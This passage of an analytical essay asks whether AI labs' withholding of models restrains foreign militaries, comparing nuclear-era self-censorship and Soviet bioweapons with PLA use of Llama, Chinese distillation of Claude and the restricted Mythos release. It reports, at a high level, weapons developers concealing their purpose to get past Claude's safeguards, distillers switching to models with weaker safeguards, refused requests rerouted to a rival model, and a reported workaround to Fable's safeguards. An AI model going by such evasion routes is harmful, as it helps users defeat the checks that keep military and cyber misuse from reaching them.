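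This is about as favourable a case for withholding research as history offers. The Germans were skilled enough to use the result but had failed to obtain it themselves, and those are the narrow conditions under which Shevlane and Dafoe expect withholding to work. Nobody in America could have predicted that Bothe's measurement would mislead his colleagues, so the physicists could not have known in advance that these conditions would hold.

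### How Flyorov noticed the silence

Soviet physicists had followed foreign research closely. In *Letter from V.A. Maslov to the People's Commissar of Defence of USSR*, Maslov (1941) urged the military use of atomic energy, relying on recent papers, most of them published abroad. Other Soviet scientists were less enthusiastic. The Wilson Center's *Conclusion of the Radium Institute of the Academy of Sciences* (1941) described practical use of the energy from fission as a "more or less distant prospect". After Germany invaded in June 1941, most Soviet physicists moved to war work and nuclear research stopped.

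Georgy Flyorov, a young physicist who had helped to discover that uranium nuclei sometimes split without being struck, wanted to resume nuclear research. Looking through American journals, he found that they had stopped publishing new papers on nuclear physics. According to a review in The New York Review of Books of David Holloway's history of the Soviet bomb, he correctly concluded that the Americans had a secret nuclear project. In April 1942 he wrote to Stalin that the Soviet Union urgently needed its own.

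American self-censorship had therefore kept the details from foreign readers but alerted one of them to the programme. The disappearance of an entire subject was much easier to notice than a single missing paper, which would hardly have stood out because physicists often take months to publish.

It is unclear how much Flyorov's letter changed. Högselius and Klüppelberg write in *Bomb Geographies* that Soviet intelligence learned of the British and American efforts shortly after the German invasion, and that its reports made the Kremlin more interested in its own nuclear scientists. The Wilson Center's document collection *Pervukhin, Mikhail* attributes the small programme that Stalin began in late 1942 or early 1943 to both pressure from scientists and intelligence reports. Stalin made the programme a high priority only after the United States bombed Hiroshima in August 1945, according to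 Physics Today's *History of the Soviet Atomic Industry*. The silence in the journals was probably a minor cause compared with espionage and Hiroshima.

Szilard and his colleagues wanted to keep Germany behind while their own side went ahead. They were not trying to reassure anyone or get both sides to hold back, and several of them went on to help build the American bomb. A Soviet official correctly saw the silence as a sign of weapons work.

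### The pause in genetic engineering

By 1973 biologists could join DNA from different organisms and copy the combined DNA in bacteria. This technique, recombinant DNA, is the basis of genetic engineering. In July 1974 a group led by Paul Berg of Stanford University published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments. These included giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and inserting DNA from cancer-causing or other animal viruses into bacteria.

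Researchers seem to have widely observed the pause. In February 1975 about 140 scientists from several countries, including the Soviet Union, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They agreed that most of the work could resume if researchers took precautions matched to the estimated risk, such as using sealed rooms and bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. The US National Institutes of Health turned this approach into guidelines in 1976, and other countries adopted similar rules.

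Asilomar is a good example of a norm spreading among scientists. They had to give up very little, since the pause lasted only months, and research funders could enforce the rules that followed. But Asilomar was meant to prevent accidents. The organisers deliberately left biological weapons off the agenda, so it would be unfair to say that the conference failed to restrain armies.

### A treaty without inspections

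President Nixon ended the American offensive biological weapons programme in November 1969, and the United States destroyed its stockpiles over the next few years. Britain proposed a treaty banning such weapons altogether. According to *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014), testimony prepared for the US Congress, the United States and the Soviet Union kept the British draft's bans on developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons but dropped its ban on research and its provisions for on-site verification. States signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972, and it came into force in March 1975. A member that suspected cheating could complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

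At the end of 1971, a few months before the Biological Weapons Convention was signed, the Soviet leadership approved a massive expansion of its biological weapons programme. This was more than two years before Berg's letter, so Asilomar could not have prevented the decision. At most, the conference could have given Soviet scientists a reason to stop.

The records of this decision remain classified. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) therefore relies largely on accounts by former scientists in the programme, most of whom had no access to high-level decisions. Many of them named the biochemist Yuri Ovchinnikov as the person who did most to win political support. Ovchinnikov advised the Politburo, the Soviet Union's supreme decision-making body, and knew that Soviet biology was far behind the West's. A later defector reported hearing from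 friends that Ovchinnikov wrote a memorandum in 1970 or early 1971 urging the use of modern biotechnology for weapons.

Colleagues quoted Ovchinnikov as saying that nobody in the Central Committee would pay for medicine, but "offer one weapon and you'll get full support". Zilinskas does not know whether the quotation is genuine. Several former weapons scientists told him and Leitenberg, his co-author on a history of the programme, that Ovchinnikov had little interest in weapons and wanted influence and research money. If they were right, a leading scientist persuaded the armed forces to take up a new technology because that was the surest way to fund his field. This is the reverse of the process by which scientists are supposed to make their government more cautious.

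### Why the American renunciation did not persuade Moscow

Some Soviet defence officials thought biological weapons were ineffective and unnecessary for a country with nuclear weapons. Zilinskas suggests that Nixon's decision may have strengthened their view, because the United States had concluded that the weapons had little military use. Though tentative, this is the best sign in either case that one country's restraint can help people in another who favour restraint.

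General Yefim Smirnov, who had run the Soviet programme since the 1950s, opposed them, probably arguing that the Americans had simply moved their weapons work to private companies and universities. The KGB, the Soviet security service, told scientists in the programme that the United States was still developing biological weapons. In August 1972 the Soviet health minister led a visit to former American weapons laboratories that were becoming cancer research centres, and complained that it was superficial.

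Soviet officers may have believed some of this because they assumed America worked like their own country. In 1970 a journal of the US Army's staff college published an article about weapons that would harm only certain ethnic groups. In the Soviet Union, an article like that would almost always have signalled official approval. Soviet planners were also putting much of their own programme into Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation, so they could presumably easily imagine the Americans doing something similar.

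After Nixon's announcement, and until mid-1971, the FBI and the US Army used a double agent to tell the Soviets that the United States was secretly continuing its programme. *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (Bangor Daily News, 2012) reported that Leitenberg and Zilinskas thought such false stories might have led to a large expansion of Soviet work on anthrax. After interviewing Soviet officials and scientists, Leitenberg concluded that the deception did not affect the broader decision to violate the Convention. Both could be true, since the deception might have changed what the Soviet programme made without being the reason it existed.

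Nixon's renunciation was a much stronger signal than a lab's decision to withhold a model. It came from a head of state, the United States gave up a whole class of weapons, and journalists watched the destruction. If this did not convince the officials who mattered in Moscow, a company's announcement is unlikely to do so unless outsiders can check it.

### Scale and discovery

The expanded programme had 40 to 50 facilities for research, development and production, and a large test site on an island in the Aral Sea. At least seven or eight of its plants were meant to make thousands of tons of biological agents within a year of an order to prepare for war. The programme's scientists tried to use genetic engineering to make pathogens deadlier, hardier and more resistant to antibiotics. Antibiotic resistance was one of the traits Berg's group had asked scientists not to give to new kinds of bacteria.

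By 1990 the Soviet Union had tested 13 agents together with ways of delivering them. After nearly two decades of funded, secret work, its scientists had also created new strains in the laboratory, but its stockpile apparently still consisted of conventional strains that had not been genetically modified. There is no evidence that Western caution caused this delay. Western biologists had published their basic methods, and the pause was never meant to keep those methods from the Soviet Union.

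Western officials had suspected a violation since 1979, when an anthrax outbreak killed dozens of people in the city of Sverdlovsk. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and other states could not disprove this because they had no right to inspect. The breakthrough came in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a major Soviet laboratory, defected to Britain. Leitenberg dates the defection to October and Zilinskas to March. Between May 1990 and July 1991, American and British leaders and officials pressed Mikhail Gorbachev and his foreign minister up to fifteen times to close the programme. Gorbachev knew about it but denied that it existed. His successor, Boris Yeltsin, admitted to it in 1992 under American pressure.

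Later events show that access to facilities helps outsiders judge whether weapons work has stopped. American and European aid programmes to convert the Biopreparat and agriculture ministry facilities gave outsiders access, and Leitenberg reports that this provided assurance that the facilities had turned to legitimate civilian work. Russia also agreed in 1992 to open its defence ministry's biological facilities, but talks on how to do so collapsed in 1996. The ministry's three main laboratories were still closed to outsiders when Leitenberg testified in 2014, and he could not say whether they were continuing an offensive programme.

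### How AI labs differ

AI labs can keep secrets more easily than the physicists could, but they lose more by holding back. A physicist under Breit's plan lost little, because a later publication with the original date would still give him credit. A company that withholds a product loses revenue, and a rival may take its customers permanently. Joliot worried that silence would cost his group research money, and a lab with investors has more reason to worry. AI also has no equivalent of the *Physical Review*, through which one committee could see most of the important work before anyone else did.

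An AI model is also a finished product that people can copy. If Germany had learned Fermi's figure for carbon, it would still have needed large amounts of pure graphite and uranium, and the industry to use them. The Soviet Union had excellent intelligence on the American bomb but still employed hundreds of thousands of people on its atomic project in the late 1940s. Someone who steals a model's weights needs only suitable computers to run it. A lab that withholds its weights therefore denies a foreign army much more than a physicist did by withholding a measurement, but it also loses much more from a single theft.

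The labs' ties to governments make their silence harder to interpret. In 1940 the American government left the censorship of uranium research to the scientists, but Flyorov still concluded from the missing papers that there was a state weapons project. Some frontier labs already work for their country's armed forces, so when one of them stops publishing on a subject, a foreign analyst cannot rule out classified work. Smirnov probably made the false claim that American companies had taken over the government's biological weapons research, but a Chinese or Russian general would be right to say today that American companies supply the Pentagon with AI.

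## How far do foreign militaries depend on what the labs release?

Military AI ranges from cameras that recognise tanks to agents that break into government networks, and its dependence on frontier labs varies widely. Drones need almost nothing from these labs, while staff work such as intelligence analysis and programming needs a capable language model, though not necessarily an American one. Cyber operations probably gain most from the strongest models, so a lab's caution is most likely to constrain a foreign military in that area.

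Most of the public evidence concerns China and comes from American companies, think tanks and politicians. The Chinese government rejects much of it. People working on weapons in China, Russia and Yemen seem to have used American models despite the labs' rules, but nobody has shown that a resulting system entered service.

### Drones, staff work and cyber operations

A drone that finds its own targets needs a model small enough to run on the aircraft, because an enemy can jam its radio link. The model only has to recognise certain objects quickly, so its makers mainly need suitable pictures, chips and field trials. Armed forces were working on this kind of recognition before today's chatbots existed. According to *Code, Command, and Conflict*, a white paper from Harvard's Belfer Center, the Pentagon set up Project Maven in April 2017 and used neural networks to recognise and classify targets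 in battlefield data. Google researchers published the design behind today's language models two months later.

Chinese researchers have done similar work. In a 2024 paper, a group at the PLA's National University of Defense Technology described shrinking an image-processing model so that a drone could analyse live video and support targeting decisions after losing contact with its operators. Baptista (2026) covers the paper in *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems*, a Reuters review of more than 80 Chinese papers and patents. The group used distillation, which engineers often use to make a smaller version of a model they already have. Baptista names no American model as the source.

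Planning, intelligence analysis and programming call for a general language model. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University, for example, used a DeepSeek model to generate military simulations automatically. Much of this work involves secret documents, so an army has good reason to prefer an open-weight model, which it can run on its own network, to a somewhat stronger one on a foreign company's server.

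Breaking into a defended network takes many steps, and a weak model can fail at any of them. Finding an unknown flaw is harder still. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report on abuse of the company's Claude models, describes a group of Russian-speaking hackers who automated much of an espionage campaign. Their AI agents ran deceptive email operations, sorted hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data, and reworked the group's malware when security products detected it. The group targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, and stole the complete development software for a drone's vision system. According to The Straits Times' *Weapons, spying and cyber operations*, Anthropic's attribution matches public reporting on Midnight Blizzard, which the US government has linked to Russia's foreign intelligence service.

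These hackers used generally available models. Anthropic keeps its stronger Mythos models from the public, so the case doesn't show how much more a stronger model would have helped. A spy agency can evidently do a lot with generally available models, though it is reasonable to believe that cyber operations gain most from the strongest ones.

### Meta's Llama and an unenforceable licence

The best-known case of a foreign military using an American model is ChatBIT, a chatbot for gathering and processing military intelligence, though it is now mostly of historical interest. Six Chinese researchers from three institutions, two of them under the PLA's Academy of Military Science, published a paper on it in 2024. Pomfret and Pang report in *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* that the group adapted an early 13-billion-parameter version of Llama, whose weights Meta had made public,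 using 100,000 records of military dialogue.

Meta's terms prohibited the use of Llama for military purposes, warfare and espionage. The company told Reuters that any use by the PLA was unauthorised, but it could do little to enforce the terms once others had the weights.

ChatBIT was probably less impressive than first reported. Pomfret and Pang wrote that it outperformed models roughly 90% as capable as GPT-4. Cheung (2024), in *PRC Adapts Meta's Llama for Military and Security AI Applications*, identifies the competitor as Vicuna-13B, another small model built on Llama. The 90% figure came from an earlier, separate claim about Vicuna-13B. ChatBIT's developers compared the two models on BLEU and ROUGE, tests that score how closely a model's wording matches a reference answer. A higher score is weak evidence of military value, and the developers did not say whether ChatBIT had entered service.

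Joelle Pineau, then a vice president of AI research at Meta, called the 100,000 records "a drop in the ocean" next to the trillions of words and word fragments used to train most language models. That comparison is a little unfair because adapting a finished model takes far less data than training one from scratch, which is why open weights are useful to a military with a small AI budget.

Other parts of the Chinese defence industry experimented with Llama. Researchers at the Aviation Industry Corporation of China used Llama 2 to help plan radar jamming in a simulation, and reported that their system's scores rose by 25 to 31%. A group at the arms maker NORINCO studied how language models could control simulated troops in training exercises. Both were research projects, and neither involved a weapon in use.

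In a statement quoted by Fortune (2024), Meta called the role of a single outdated model "irrelevant", partly because Chinese companies were releasing open models at least as fast as American companies. Meta had an interest in saying so. The PLA researchers had chosen Llama over the Chinese models they could then get, so it presumably had some value to them. Within months, however, the Chinese alternatives were much better.

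### What Chinese military researchers publish

A larger body of evidence appeared in July 2026. Sunny Cheung, a fellow at the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank, had analysed more than 60 Chinese papers. Reuters checked them and found about two dozen more military-linked cases. Cheung (2026), in *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use*, and Baptista both concluded that PLA-linked researchers had trained Chinese systems on the outputs of American models.

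The clearest example comes from PLA Unit 96941. A Reuters article carried by NDTV describes it as a military intelligence and cyber-warfare unit in Beijing, while Cheung thinks it may belong to the PLA Rocket Force, whose unit numbers begin with 96. Its researchers considered outside models unsuitable for handling classified information, so they had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 write summaries of software code and used these to train a Chinese model that could run entirely inside military networks. They found no significant difference between the two models' summaries in accuracy, completeness or concision. Once the Chinese model worked, the unit no longer needed OpenAI for this task, though summarising code is a narrow skill.

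Other groups used American models to prepare training data. Researchers at Xidian University, working with a counterterrorism laboratory of the People's Armed Police, had OpenAI's InstructGPT generate eight answers to each question and corrected the weaker ones by hand. Researchers at the North University of China, which has close links to the weapons industry, used Claude 3 Haiku to write training examples for a program that classifies social media posts. Anthropic told Reuters that it does not provide commercial access to Claude in China.

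Cheung estimates that these papers were published one to two years after the experiments they describe, so the researchers were working with the frontier models of 2023 and 2024. He treats the papers as a minimum estimate of Chinese capabilities, and secret projects are presumably never published. But the papers could also overstate those capabilities, because researchers like to publish successes and a method that works in a paper may never be deployed.

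Some of the evidence is also weaker than it looks. One of the papers Cheung cites is about planting a hidden flaw in a model that several parties train together, not copying Claude or GPT. He notes that most distillation for public security seems to start from Chinese models. Three of his footnotes appear to be mixed up, so a claim about removing watermarks from copied models cites a paper on classifying text. More importantly, Cheung and Reuters were looking for distillation, so their examples cannot show what share of Chinese military research relies on American models. Cheung describes distillation of Western models as important to Chinese AI but "not decisive".

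China rejects the accusations. It says Washington is seeking AI "hegemonism" and argues that American companies have engaged in similar practices. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai treats the American complaints as a new round of technology controls, driven by unease over China's progress with open models. Some PLA researchers worry that others will copy Chinese models. In January 2026, a group at the Army Engineering University proposed ways to keep a model's public answers from revealing information about its reasoning.

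### Chinese models in the PLA's purchases

Purchasing records are better evidence than research papers of what an army intends to use, because the army is spending money. The security company Recorded Future studied such records in 2025. Its findings, as described in NZ Herald's *The name is Bot, James Bot*, suggest that Chinese military and intelligence agencies quickly switched from Western and other open models to DeepSeek. DeepSeek released a model to rival OpenAI's in late December 2024, and its technology was appearing in military procurement records by the end of February.

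The most detailed recent account is a joint report by the House Select Committee on China and the House Homeland Security Committee (2026). IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) describes three of the purchases in that report. In October 2024 the PLA wanted Zhipu's GLM models for an office network, where it could adapt them for local use. In January 2026 it wanted servers for a command system that could run both DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen. In July 2026 it specified DeepSeek for a cyber range, a set of computers on which personnel practise, and asked that the model support "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration".

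A procurement notice records what a buyer wants, which may differ from what it gets or how it uses the product. The committees did not identify a live operation in which the PLA had used DeepSeek. Recorded Future could often see that the military was buying models and servers but not what they were for, and China has tightened control over this information in the past two years. The House report's two Republican chairmen also had a political purpose, which was to discourage American companies from using Chinese models. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that they drew partly on classified briefings, which outsiders cannot check.

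Even so, the purchases fit what is known about the Chinese market. Luong (2026) found in *Two Loops*, a paper for a US congressional commission on China, that most Chinese labs publish their models' weights and that their best models have come close to the leading Western ones despite a shortage of computing power. An army that can download such a model and run it on its own servers has little reason to depend on an American company for staff work.

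The PLA may still depend on an American lab indirectly. The House committees concluded that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. If so, an American lab that prevented distillation of its models would slow the Chinese companies that supply the PLA, even if the PLA never used the lab's products itself.

### Distillation as an indirect route

Anthropic reported in September 2026 that seven Chinese labs had run distillation campaigns against Claude since February. The labs mainly wanted its step-by-step reasoning, along with its ability to write code and carry out long tasks. Anthropic does not allow access from China, so the labs generally used intermediaries with large numbers of fraudulent accounts, or bought records of other people's conversations with Claude. The table gives the totals Anthropic published for five of the labs, and daily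 averages calculated from those totals. The averages for Alibaba and Moonshot assume that their counts cover all of May, June and July.

| Company | Exchanges observed | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | over 151 million | May to July | about 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | over 23 million | May to July | about 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | about 860,000 |
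| Zhipu | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | about 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | about 20,000 |

The totals do not measure how much each company's models improved. Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude and presented its answers as their own, so part of this traffic served customers as well as supplying training data. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up text it had already collected. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the subject, and outsiders cannot check its attributions without its account records. Moonshot had already denied the Trump administration's allegation that it built its Kimi K3 model through distillation.

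Some people in military organisations apparently used Claude without knowing it. One Moonshot customer, who Anthropic thinks was probably affiliated with the PLA, asked Kimi to analyse surveillance footage of one person and got an answer from Claude. DeepSeek similarly forwarded requests to Claude from someone working with data from a Russian agency associated with the defence ministry. A foreign official could therefore mistakenly believe that a department uses only Chinese AI.

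A copied model does not inherit the original's safeguards, but sources disagree about how much of the original's ability it gains. Trevor Koverko, co-founder of the data company Sapien, told Reuters that distillation transfers selected capabilities into a cheaper system and does not make its owner independent of frontier AI. Anthropic says its research found broader effects: a model trained on Claude's reasoning can become better at dangerous biological or cyber work even if the copied exchanges contain little about either. Both could be right if the copy improves across many subjects but remains weaker than the original.

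Zhipu's campaign is the most relevant to armed forces. Before releasing GLM 5.3, Zhipu's researchers tried to copy the cyber abilities of leading American models. According to Anthropic, they started with Fable, its strongest generally available model, but gave up because the model's cyber safeguards spoiled the results. They then turned to a leading model from another American lab and to Anthropic's older Opus 4.6, because they judged the safeguards on both to be weaker. Anthropic's caution did hinder Zhipu, but much of the benefit depended on how cautious other American labs were.

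The House committees reported that people associated with a PLA cyber intelligence unit had visited Zhipu's headquarters several times, most recently in August 2026. The committees had only "moderate confidence" that the visits amounted to a channel between the unit and the company, and did not say what the visitors discussed. An article in Just Security argues that capabilities taken from American models can reach the Chinese armed forces through military-civil fusion, the state's policy of combining civilian and military technology. Zhipu is a plausible example, but there is no public evidence that it gave the military anything it had copied.

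American labs can do little to stop distillation by banning it in their contracts. Cheung cites a legal scholar at Xiangtan University who considers such bans practically unenforceable because copyright protects a work's expression, not the capabilities that distillation copies. The scholar proposes that China let its companies copy foreign models for a fixed fee, with or without the owners' consent.

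### Weapons work on Claude

Anthropic's report is also the best evidence of weapons developers using a frontier lab's own service. It covers activity that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and describes six cases involving conventional weapons: three in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen. Anthropic found them by investigating user accounts. In the four cases that involved designing weapons, the developers already had the hardware and relevant expertise and used Claude for the software. They concealed their purpose and got past the safeguards and access controls.

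One Chinese user built software for planning attacks on air defences. The software ranked an opponent's radars and missile sites by value and vulnerability and calculated how to allocate jamming aircraft. During the project, the user changed the default scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan, including air bases and a command bunker. Account information linked the user to Chinese research institutions, among them the PLA's Academy of Military Sciences.

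Another user drafted a proposal of more than 200 pages for a system to protect ships from torpedoes, and had Claude critique each draft as a hostile reviewer. Anthropic thinks this user was associated with a defence manufacturer hoping to sell to the Chinese navy, but could not identify the company. The third Chinese case was intelligence work. The user collected public information on foreign microwave weapons and their suppliers, and wrote briefings for senior party, military or security officials.

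In Russia, a small team of apparent freelancers worked on a swarm of attack drones that could choose targets, including people, and detonate without human approval. They trained its recognition software on footage from the war in Ukraine and tested parts of the system in simulation and on real circuit boards. They claimed to have state funding, including from the defence ministry, but Anthropic could not confirm this and did not consider them a state body. A frontier model helped to write much of the software surrounding the drones' vision system, though drone vision itself doesn't require such a model. In the other Russian case, a purchasing manager used Claude to find ways around European export controls.

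The Yemeni group was working on a guided rocket and two longer-range missile programmes. It test-fired the rocket, apparently without success, and within hours asked Claude what had gone wrong. Anthropic has no evidence that the group fielded a working weapon. The group was based in northern Yemen, most of which is controlled by the Iran-aligned Houthi movement, but The Straits Times notes that Anthropic did not identify the group's members as Houthis. In a separate case, an operator linked to Iran used Claude to turn public information into targeting recommendations against US naval forces.

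China's foreign ministry said it was not aware of Anthropic's report. It added that China believes AI should be developed for good and opposes distortions and smears against the country. The Russian embassy in Washington did not answer questions about the allegations.

Anthropic selected these cases because they were notable and new, so their number can't be used to estimate how common such work is. The company can detect only some Claude users, and a competent programme that runs a Chinese model on its own computers would never appear in its records. It also acknowledged seeing only a limited part of the Yemeni programme, and in several cases it had to infer who the customer was.

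Anthropic said that no misuse case involved Fable or a Mythos-class model, except for one case of distillation, presumably Zhipu's attempt on Fable. It had seen no distillation attempts against Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview. This is encouraging for restricted release, but Fable was available for only part of the period, and some misuse may have gone unnoticed. All of the weapons work used models that Anthropic had judged safe enough for general release, so withholding Mythos could not have prevented it. The only protection was Anthropic's usage policy and its ability to enforce it.

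### Does using an American model mean needing one?

Some people with good Chinese models still evade labs' controls to use the best American ones, which suggests that they find the access valuable. The Chinese user who worked on air defences had another model running on an internal network but still relied on Claude to help build the software. Alibaba launched its distillation campaign from more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts and moved to a new set when Anthropic banned the first.

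These cases are equally signs that users can get around the restrictions and turn to other models. One of Anthropic's biological cases involved an online platform that served researchers at both civilian and military institutions in countries where Claude is not available. Its developer set it up to send a competitor's model any requests that Claude would refuse. Anthropic banned the associated accounts in May 2026, but the operator returned within days.

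Measuring dependence requires knowing how much slower or worse the same work goes with the best available substitute. Nobody has published such a comparison for a military project. Switching to substitutes would probably set the PLA back modestly in staff work, where Chinese models are close behind American ones, and more in cyber operations, where Zhipu's researchers worked hard to copy American abilities.

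Small armed groups may depend on the labs more than large states do. The Yemeni group knew about rockets but used several instances of Claude in place of human programmers. This puts it in what Shevlane and Dafoe call the Goldilocks zone, where a group can use help that it could not easily produce itself. But by the time Anthropic closed the accounts, the group had already built simulation tools that work without Claude or an internet connection.

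## What happened when labs withheld models of military value?

The weapons developers whom Anthropic caught were using its publicly released models. In April 2026, the company gave a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to organisations that would use it to repair software. This is the fullest recent test of whether a lab's caution affects a rival state, because the model had obvious uses in espionage and war, the Chinese government took notice, and several organisations have measured how far Chinese models lag behind.

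### Mythos Preview and its first users

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced the decision on 7 April. In the preceding weeks, the company had used Mythos Preview to find thousands of unknown software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The model found nearly all of them without human guidance. One flaw had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. It let an attacker crash any OpenBSD machine just by connecting to it. In the Linux kernel, which runs most of the world's servers, the model combined several flaws so that an ordinary user could take complete control of a machine.

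The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Claude Mythos Preview independently, which matters because companies have an incentive to exaggerate what their products can do. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. It was also the first model to finish "The Last Ones", a 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. It finished in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. The simulated network had no active defenders, so AISI could not say whether Mythos Preview would get into a well-defended system.

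Anthropic gave the model to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). By then the first partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws.

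The company always meant the restriction to be temporary. It wanted to release models of this class widely once it had safeguards that could block their most dangerous outputs. In June it said that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had such safeguards yet. On 6 October it opened three tiers of access to its most capable models for qualifying security professionals.

Anthropic also gave a national reason for its actions, writing that the United States and its allies "must maintain a decisive lead in AI technology". It said it was discussing the model's offensive and defensive abilities with American officials. A Chinese planner reading the announcement would have learned that American companies had a powerful tool for breaking into computers and that its maker wanted the United States to stay ahead.

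### The request in Singapore

Later in April, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, organised a conference in Singapore. A representative of a Chinese think tank approached Anthropic staff there and asked the company to change its policy so that China could use Mythos. Anthropic refused. Such unofficial meetings often let governments test an idea before they raise it formally. The New York Times first reported the request on 12 May, and *美中AI競爭升溫 紐時：中國智庫爭取Anthropic開放模型遭拒* (2026), in Taiwan's Liberty Times (自由時報), summarises its story.

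The White House's National Security Council followed the matter closely, and some officials thought Beijing was using every available channel to get the most advanced American AI. They may be right, but China also runs its hospitals and power grids on software with undiscovered flaws, so it would have had a defensive reason to ask even if it planned no attacks. Anthropic could hardly have granted access for defense without also enabling attacks.

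### Washington suspends access

By June Anthropic had two newer models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Fable 5 was on general sale with safeguards against misuse for hacking. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), on the afternoon of 12 June the government ordered it to stop all foreign nationals inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees, from using either model. Anthropic responded by disabling both models for everyone. A source familiar with Anthropic told Fortune that the company had 90 minutes to comply.

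Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards. According to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026), Amazon had found the method. Anthropic said the method amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws, and that other public models could find the same minor flaws without a workaround. Officials reportedly also suspected that someone in China had gained access to Mythos. Nobody has published evidence for this, and Anthropic said the White House had not raised the suspicion with the company.

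Until then, American export controls had mainly covered AI chips and hardware, as the German broadcaster DW noted. The New York Times called the order "unusually expansive" because it could stop Anthropic's employees in allied countries such as Canada and Britain from using the models.

On 26 June the Commerce Department relented and allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to some "trusted partners", according to CNA's *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos to 'trusted partners'* (2026). More than 100 American companies and institutions regained access, according to South China Morning Post's *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026), which attributed Washington's aggressive approach partly to concern about military intelligence users in China and Russia. The same day, OpenAI said that, at the government's request, it was delaying the full launch of GPT-5.6 and giving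 it only to a small group of vetted partners, whose details it had shared with the authorities.

In April a company decided who could use its model, but by the end of June the US government was deciding too. This probably made denial stronger, because a government can restrict every American lab at once. Anthropic could not stop Zhipu, the Chinese lab that tried to copy Fable's cyber abilities, from turning to another American company. But the government's involvement made reassurance harder, because the models now looked like assets of the American state.

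### How people in China reacted

The first Chinese commentators were fairly respectful. ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos*, a collection of translated reactions from April, describes the mood in the technology press as slightly grudging esteem and reports that few people loudly doubted Anthropic's claims. A pseudonymous writer for the technology outlet GeekPark defended the decision to withhold the model but added that nobody yet knew whether it was right.

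Founder Park, GeekPark's sister publication for entrepreneurs, was gloomier. It argued that Chinese labs would struggle to catch up if the best models were no longer on sale, because they could not distil such models and would find it hard even to learn how they worked. At least some people in the Chinese industry therefore expected withholding to hurt Chinese labs. Founder Park also used the phrase "protection money" for a scenario in which Anthropic warned the world about a dangerous capability and then sold protection to companies whose values it approved of.

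By June, Chinese security companies were presenting Mythos as a reason to build their own tools. Zhou Hongyi, founder of the security company 360 Group, compared Mythos to an atomic weapon at a conference in Beijing. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Tech Giants and Academic Institutions Mobilize Against AI-Driven Cyber Threats* (2026) reports that Chinese firms unveiled TuLongFeng, an AI agent that looks for flaws and simulates break-ins, and YiTianZhen, an automated defence system. Xidian University formed a training alliance of eight universities and companies including Huawei and Alibaba. The alliance opened a range for practising cyber attack and defence, which ChinaTechNews says will also host military drills.

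It is hard to tell how much of this Mythos caused. Zhou sells security products, so he gains when customers are frightened. A university alliance and a new cyber range probably took longer to plan than the three months since Anthropic's announcement, and their organisers may have used Mythos to argue for work already under way. ChinaTechNews writes about China in alarmed terms and does not name the analysts it cites.

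The government's worry is better documented. In August, people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that officials in Beijing feared Mythos could serve as an offensive weapon and asked why Anthropic was denying China access to it "for normal purposes". The Business Times' *China is getting more anxious about Mythos ahead of Trump-Xi meeting*, which carried the report, adds that China was drawing up possible responses, including sanctions on American AI developers, in case Washington acted against Chinese AI companies. On 31 August, Deccan Chronicle's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026) reported that China had openly rebuked Anthropic.

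Two weeks later, a minister raised the concern in an article for the journal of China's internet regulator. He was Chen Yixin, who heads the Ministry of State Security, the country's main civilian intelligence agency. *China's spy chief names two US AI models as a cyber threat* (Stan, 2026) reports that he named Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber. In his view, AI began with these models to make finding flaws and writing malware markedly more efficient, which seriously endangered China's critical infrastructure. He gave no example of an attack.

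### Reassurance or alarm

Nothing in these reactions suggests that the restriction reassured anyone in Beijing. Some of the alarm was about the model's abilities, and a public release would have caused that too, perhaps more, since criminals would also have had the model. But officials also resented being excluded, and the restriction directly caused that resentment.

Beijing had little reason to see Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos from China as evidence of American restraint. The US government was among the model's users, so the decision was as consistent with a country that was racing as with one that was holding back. Within about a week of the report of Beijing's anxiety, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also called the Chinese Communist Party "the most capable threat" among authoritarian governments.

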